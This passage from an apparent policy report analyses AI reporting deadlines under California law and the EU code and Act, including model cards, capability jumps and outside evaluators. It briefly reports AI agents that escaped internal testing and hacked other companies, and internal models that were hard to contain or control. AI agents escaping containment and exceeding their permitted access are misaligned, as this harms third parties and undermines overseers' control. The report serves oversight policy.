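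Under the present definitions, the regulator is unlikely to receive too many reports. The greater danger is that nobody on its staff can tell a serious log from a routine one. A duty to report near misses would make volume a concern, because even monthly batches could be too large to read in full. The regulator would then need the reports in a standard format that software can sort, and someone to check a sample of those the software sets aside.

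The three states will also duplicate each other's work, and a developer's engineers may have to answer the same question three times. The states could reduce this duplication with little effort by using a shared form and choosing one lead state for each incident.

### A worked comparison of three designs

This example uses invented numbers to combine speed, accuracy and workload into one total loss. Developers report 100 incidents, ten of which need action by the authority. Each day of delay on one of those ten adds *c* to the loss. Hurried reports leave more open questions, and each follow-up check adds 0.5. For now, the example assumes that developers always file on the last permitted day.

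| Design | Delay | Checks | Total cost | *c* = 0.1 | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single report within 72 hours | 3 days | 60 | 30*c* + 30 | 33 | 45 | 60 |
| Single report within 15 days | 15 days | 10 | 150*c* + 5 | 20 | 80 | 155 |
| 24-hour notice, full report later | 1 day | 90 | 10*c* + 45 | 46 | 50 | 55 |

The 15-day report has the lowest cost when *c* is below about 0.21, the 72-hour report when *c* is between about 0.21 and 0.75, and the 24-hour notice when *c* is above 0.75. The 24-hour notice starts to cost less than the 15-day report at about 0.29, but the 72-hour report still costs less than either at that point.

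If a check takes an official half a day, then *c* = 1 means that a day's delay does as much harm as losing one official's working day. A day's delay over a known hole in a health agency's website surely does more harm than that, so *c* should be well above 0.75 for a break-in. It may be near zero for a failed intrusion that ended a month ago, so a single deadline would be wrong for at least one of these cases.

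The result depends on the number of checks and the share of incidents that need action. If the later full report answered enough questions to cut the notice's checks from 90 to 68, the single 72-hour report would not be the best design at any value of *c*. If two incidents in 100 need action instead of ten, every crossing point is five times as high, and the 15-day report is best until *c* passes 1.

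When developers choose to file matters even more. In the earlier example of developers who file as soon as they understand an incident, the average delay was 4 days under a 15-day window and 2.2 days under a 72-hour one. At *c* = 1, those delays give totals of 45 for the 15-day report, 52 for the 72-hour report and 55 for the notice, which reverses the order in the table. The case for a short deadline therefore depends heavily on the assumption that companies wait to file even after they understand an incident, and the securities evidence supports that assumption only for filers who had little left to find out.

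The sum also leaves out any delay between a report's arrival and officials acting on it. One official would need 45 working days for the 90 checks, so a queue would form if all 100 incidents came in a single month. At *c* = 1 and with last-day filing, the 24-hour notice is better than the 72-hour report by only 5. That advantage would disappear if the extra checks made officials half a day slower to act on each of the ten urgent incidents.

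## When to report evaluation results and jumps in capability

When an AI agent breaks into a server, the victim may have its own record of the date. No outsider has such a record when a model becomes much better at hacking, because the change happens inside the company during training. The company itself learns of the change only by running tests or watching the model work. A reporting deadline might run from the date of testing or the date of release, and the company can move either one because it decides when to test and release the model.

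Existing rules tie these reports to a model's release, a calendar date, or the amount of computing used in training.

### Reports due at release

California requires developers to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with, deploying" a frontier model that is new or "substantially modified". A large developer's report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A model card or system card, the document developers usually publish about a new model and its testing, is enough if it contains all of this information.

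"Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party for use. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count. A company can therefore use a new model internally for a year without publishing a report. It may have good reasons to delay release, such as unfinished safeguards, but in the meantime the model can write the company's software and help with its research.

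The EU code requires companies to send the AI Office a longer, confidential document, called a Model Report, "by the time they place a model on the market". Samwald and colleagues allow up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay. The interim report covers why the company considers the risks acceptable, how it decided to proceed, and any development that materially changes the risks, such as a much more efficient design. The company can leave the test results and sample outputs for the full report. The AI Office may therefore get the company's conclusion three weeks before the evidence, while customers are already using the model.

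A company can also avoid a new report by presenting a new model as a minor update. In California, developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide when a model is "substantially modified". The EU code is stricter. It relaxes some duties, including outside evaluation, for a "similarly safe or safer" model, but only if the model's scores on relevant benchmarks are at most negligibly higher than those of a reference model the company has already assessed. The company may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.

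Neither rule clearly stops a company from improving a model in many small steps. If it releases a slightly better version every month, each may look like a minor update to the one before, even if December's version is far more capable than January's. The EU code appears to let an update that has passed its own assessment serve as the next reference model. Regulators could prevent this by comparing every update with a version that stays fixed for a year.

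### Reports due on fixed dates

California also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule". The developer chooses the other schedule and tells the office in writing. Developers file the summaries confidentially through a portal linked from the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

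With a fixed date, a summary due on 1 April is late on 2 April, and nobody has to establish when the company discovered something. But the law requires summaries of "any assessment", so a company that assessed nothing in a quarter seems to have nothing to send. It would still have to follow its own framework, which must cover risks from internal use, but the law doesn't specify how often the company must assess those risks. The law also doesn't define "reasonable", so a company could propose to report every six months and see whether the office objected.

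The EU code requires companies to update the Model Reports for their most capable models on the market at least every six months. A company can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if it counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk, or if the company will release a more capable model in less than a month. The last exception depends on the company's launch plans, so if the launch slips by two months, the AI Office could be left with an eight-month-old report. The code doesn't specify what happens in that case.

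An update is due sooner if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The company should then finish the update "within a reasonable amount of time" and send it within five business days of confirming it. Because the five days start only at confirmation, a company that is slow to confirm an update has more time to send it. If the company deliberately changes a model that is on the market, however, it must finish the new assessment before it releases the change.

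### How old the information gets

If a company reports quarterly and its findings are spread evenly over the quarter, a finding waits 45 days on average to be reported, and up to about 90. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or 3.5 points a quarter. The table shows how much the best score would rise at that rate while a finding waits.

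| Timetable | Average wait | Longest wait | Rise during average wait | Rise during longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice on the fifth business day (hypothetical) | 7 days | 7 days | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Every three months | 45 days | 90 days | 1.7 points | 3.5 points |
| Every six months | 91 days | 182 days | 3.5 points | 7 points |
| Once a year (hypothetical) | 182 days | 365 days | 7 points | 14 points |

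AI progress is uneven. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, according to Epoch AI. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken more than four months. If a company had found such a jump the day after filing a quarterly summary, the state might have relied on outdated information for another three months.

A company can deliberately cause that longest wait by running its main tests just after each filing date. Findings would wait nearly 90 days rather than 45. The same pattern could arise innocently, because staff may start the next round of tests as soon as they finish a report. In either case, an authority could limit the wait by requiring each summary to include tests from the previous 30 days, with each test's date and model version.

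These waits start only when the company has a finding, and a jump may go unnoticed until the next test. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, appropriate for most evaluations. Suppose a company tests and files reports quarterly, on unrelated dates. On average, a test would begin 45 days after a jump, the result would come 28 days later, and the report would follow after another 45 days. The best score would rise by about 4.5 points over those 118 days.

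### Notice that a model has passed a threshold

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a copy of the Act's explanatory text, a company usually knows early that its model will meet the condition because it must reserve computing power before training starts. If managers approve a large enough training run on 1 March, the notice is due by 15 March, perhaps months before the model exists.

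This date is fairly hard to manipulate, because a big training run leaves records of chips, electricity and payments. But the notice concerns the model's size, not its capabilities. Every leading model now passes the threshold, so the Commission can't tell from the notice alone whether the latest one is slightly better than its predecessor or far more dangerous. A company can also make an existing model more capable without crossing the training threshold again, by giving it better tools or more computing time for each answer.

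The European Commission may also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of their evaluation results, number of users or access to tools, as it explains in a set of questions and answers. A company may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite being above the threshold, but the Commission can reject the argument.

It is less clear whether a company owes this notice for a model it intends to keep in-house. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's exemption for research before a model reaches the market also appears in its definition of a general-purpose model. The words "will be met" clearly provide for notice before release, but a company with no plan to release the model could argue that the duty never arises. Anyone who thinks, as Andrš does, that the Act may cover in-house models would disagree.

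### Late and incomplete model cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as a "preview" on 25 March 2025 and published a six-page model card 22 days later, on 16 April. On 2 April it told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before release and that the card was "forthcoming". Google wrote in the card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. According to Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, Google publishes such reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage.

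By Google's own account, it had already done the testing and spent the three weeks on something else. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted an AI governance expert who called the resulting document "meager" and "worrisome". In August, a group of British lawmakers accused Google of breaking a commitment it had made at an international AI summit and called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Fortune, 2025).

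In California today, Google would have to publish as soon as third parties could use the model, even if it called the model a preview. Even with the full 15 business days under the EU code, the Model Report would have been due on 15 April, the day before the card appeared. OpenAI was also late, publishing the system card for its Deep Research model weeks after the model's launch in early 2025, according to Fortune.

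Since California's law took effect, at least one dispute has been about what system cards contain rather than when they appear. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which committed it to assigning each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found no such tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group alleges at least three violations of the law.

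OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said it had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra's hacking ability "critical", the highest level. The Midas Project says the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. If so, OpenAI will have difficulty defending its compliance on that category, because it either carried out the assessment and left it out of the published summaries or didn't follow its own framework. OpenAI could argue that it covered the danger under other headings, and the law doesn't prescribe a format. Before the bill passed, a California State Assembly analysis called it "very light-touch".

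A developer can therefore meet a release deadline with a card that omits the result outsiders most want to see. A regulator could check for this quickly by comparing the card with the framework, heading by heading.

### Models that stay inside the company

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. The models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed the companies could release the strongest ones safely. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The article relies on employees' accounts and gives no scores,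 so outsiders can't tell how much more powerful the internal models are.

If companies do keep these models to themselves, a rule that requires reports only at release won't cover them. The more dangerous a model seems, the longer a responsible company may hold it back, and the longer the public goes without a transparency report. Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The model could find more than 10,000 software vulnerabilities in systems thought to be highly secure. Anthropic discussed the model publicly, but another company could have said nothing, as long as it kept the model from outside users.

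Models can also do harm before release. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic agents got out of internal testing and hacked other companies. A report published at release would have come too late to warn those companies. California's quarterly summary might have reached the state in time, but only if the developer had assessed the risk and the summary had been due before the break-in.

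### Telling the government about a jump

Another approach would require a developer to notify an authority within days of finding a large rise in what its best internal model can do. Anthropic and Google had made similar voluntary promises by late 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares developers' safety practices. Anthropic said it would notify a US government body "if a model requires stronger protections than the ASL-2 Standard", a level in its safety policy. Google said it "aimed" to share information about a model that had reached a critical capability level, but only if the model posed an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety" and sharing would make AI safer. The institute found no such promise from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

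Google's conditions leave the company a lot of discretion. If it believes its safeguards work, the risk isn't "unmitigated" and it doesn't have to tell anyone. Neither promise, as the institute quotes it, specifies a number of days. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to share information about "capabilities of concern" with one another through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. The institute could not determine how they use the agreement.

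In a recent case, developers gave such notice without a legal deadline. On 2 December 2026, the US government said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. Anthropic and OpenAI then announced that they had separately found weaknesses and were working with the government, according to *AISN #87* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Working out how quickly the companies told officials would require the dates of the discoveries as well as the announcements.

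In California, a panel that Governor Gavin Newsom convened has recommended going further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor's press release of 18 November, describes independent testing through all stages of training, development and deployment. It also calls for transparency about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, and for a power to cap it. These are recommendations for new legislation, and the press release doesn't give a deadline for reporting a jump in capability.

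Such a rule would need a trigger that the developer can't easily move. The EU code already requires companies to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Crossing into a new tier could start a window of five business days for giving notice. But companies set their own tiers, and they also choose the "trigger points" for the lighter tests that the code requires during development, such as a date or an amount of training. A company could delay its notice by setting the next tier very high or by postponing a test, so a regulator would have to approve both the tiers and the trigger points.

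A simpler trigger would be a developer's decision to use a model extensively inside the company. California's law already requires a large developer's framework to explain how it reviews risk when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". That decision has a date and leaves a record, whatever the tests show. A rule could require a short notice before extensive internal use begins, just as the law now requires a public report before release. The rule would need to define "extensively", perhaps by a number of employees or a share of the company's computing power, because otherwise a company could describe months of heavy use as a trial.

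False alarms are a serious objection to notices based on test results. Suppose a company tests 100 internal versions in a year, two of which cross a threshold, and the test wrongly flags 5% of the others. The authority receives about seven notices, and about five are wrong. If the company repeats each positive test within the five days, and the errors are independent, false notices fall to about one every four years. But errors often aren't independent. If the test questions had leaked into the training data, the second test would probably be wrong for the same reason as the first.

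Some capabilities are also hard to define. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement. Developers already use AI to write code and run experiments, so a duty to report whenever AI helps to build AI would apply every working day. If developers had to report only when a model designs its successor with no human input, the reports might come far too late.

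The harm from a false alarm depends on what officials do with it. A mistaken notice that leads to a phone call does little harm, while one that led to a shutdown could cost the company millions of dollars. According to Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the California panel also wants the state to have an emergency shutdown power, but only if a company refuses to contain a system that has gone awry. Keeping notices separate from that power would give companies less reason to set their thresholds high. It would also ease what Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, calls an "evidence dilemma", in which governments risk bad policy if they act early and serious harm if they wait. Officials can receive a notice and ask questions about it before deciding on a policy.

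Companies also have a good reason to keep the timing of a breakthrough secret. A rival that learned of an unscheduled notice could infer a breakthrough without reading it. Quarterly reports don't have this problem, because every company files them whether or not it has news. A notice could give only the tier, the date and the safeguards in place, and leave out how the company achieved the result. The EU's interim report calls for more sensitive material, including new scaling laws (formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and training) and the features of more efficient designs.

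Security is a better argument for limiting details than for withholding notice. An attacker who stole a description of the encryption weaknesses could use it, but would gain much less from a one-line notice that a model had improved at cryptography. California already restricts internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The federal government has been more secretive. It announced a framework for evaluating frontier capabilities in August 2026 but did not publish it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*), so outsiders can't judge whether its thresholds are sensible or whether a company has crossed one without reporting it.

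### When outside evaluators may publish

Independent evaluators can find a jump in capability that the developer missed or preferred not to mention. The EU code requires companies to give some independent evaluators free access to the companies' most capable models on the market, and it protects evaluators from retaliation if they follow the company's disclosure procedure. Under that procedure, the company "cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days". The period starts when the company learns of the findings, and the evaluator can prove that date with an email.

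Thirty business days is about six weeks, during which the best score on Epoch's index would rise by about 1.6 points. If an evaluator starts testing on release day and takes 20 business days, the public may not see the results for ten weeks. The company can withhold them longer if that is "exceptionally necessary", for example because publication would materially increase the risk. Under the code, the company makes that judgement first, so an evaluator who disagrees would have to publish without the code's protection or complain to the AI Office.

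The limit is still useful, because a company can't wait until its next model has made the findings irrelevant. It is also much shorter than the 90 days that security researchers often allow for repairs. But it belongs to the code's rules on monitoring models after release, so it doesn't clearly cover findings about a model that only the company uses. For tests before release, the company must include any available reports from outside evaluators in its Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows, so the AI Office may read a finding well before the public does.

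A developer can also weaken the findings without blocking them. According to *California is trying to regulate its AI giants*, METR said that OpenAI had given it less time to test the o3 model than earlier models, and not enough access to data and the model's reasoning to make "robust capability assessments". OpenAI later said it was exploring ways to share more data. The article also describes a concern that companies could use their terms of service to ban independent researchers or threaten them with legal action. An evaluator that depends on a developer for access to the next model may hesitate to publish unfavorable findings about the current one, even after the 30 business days end.
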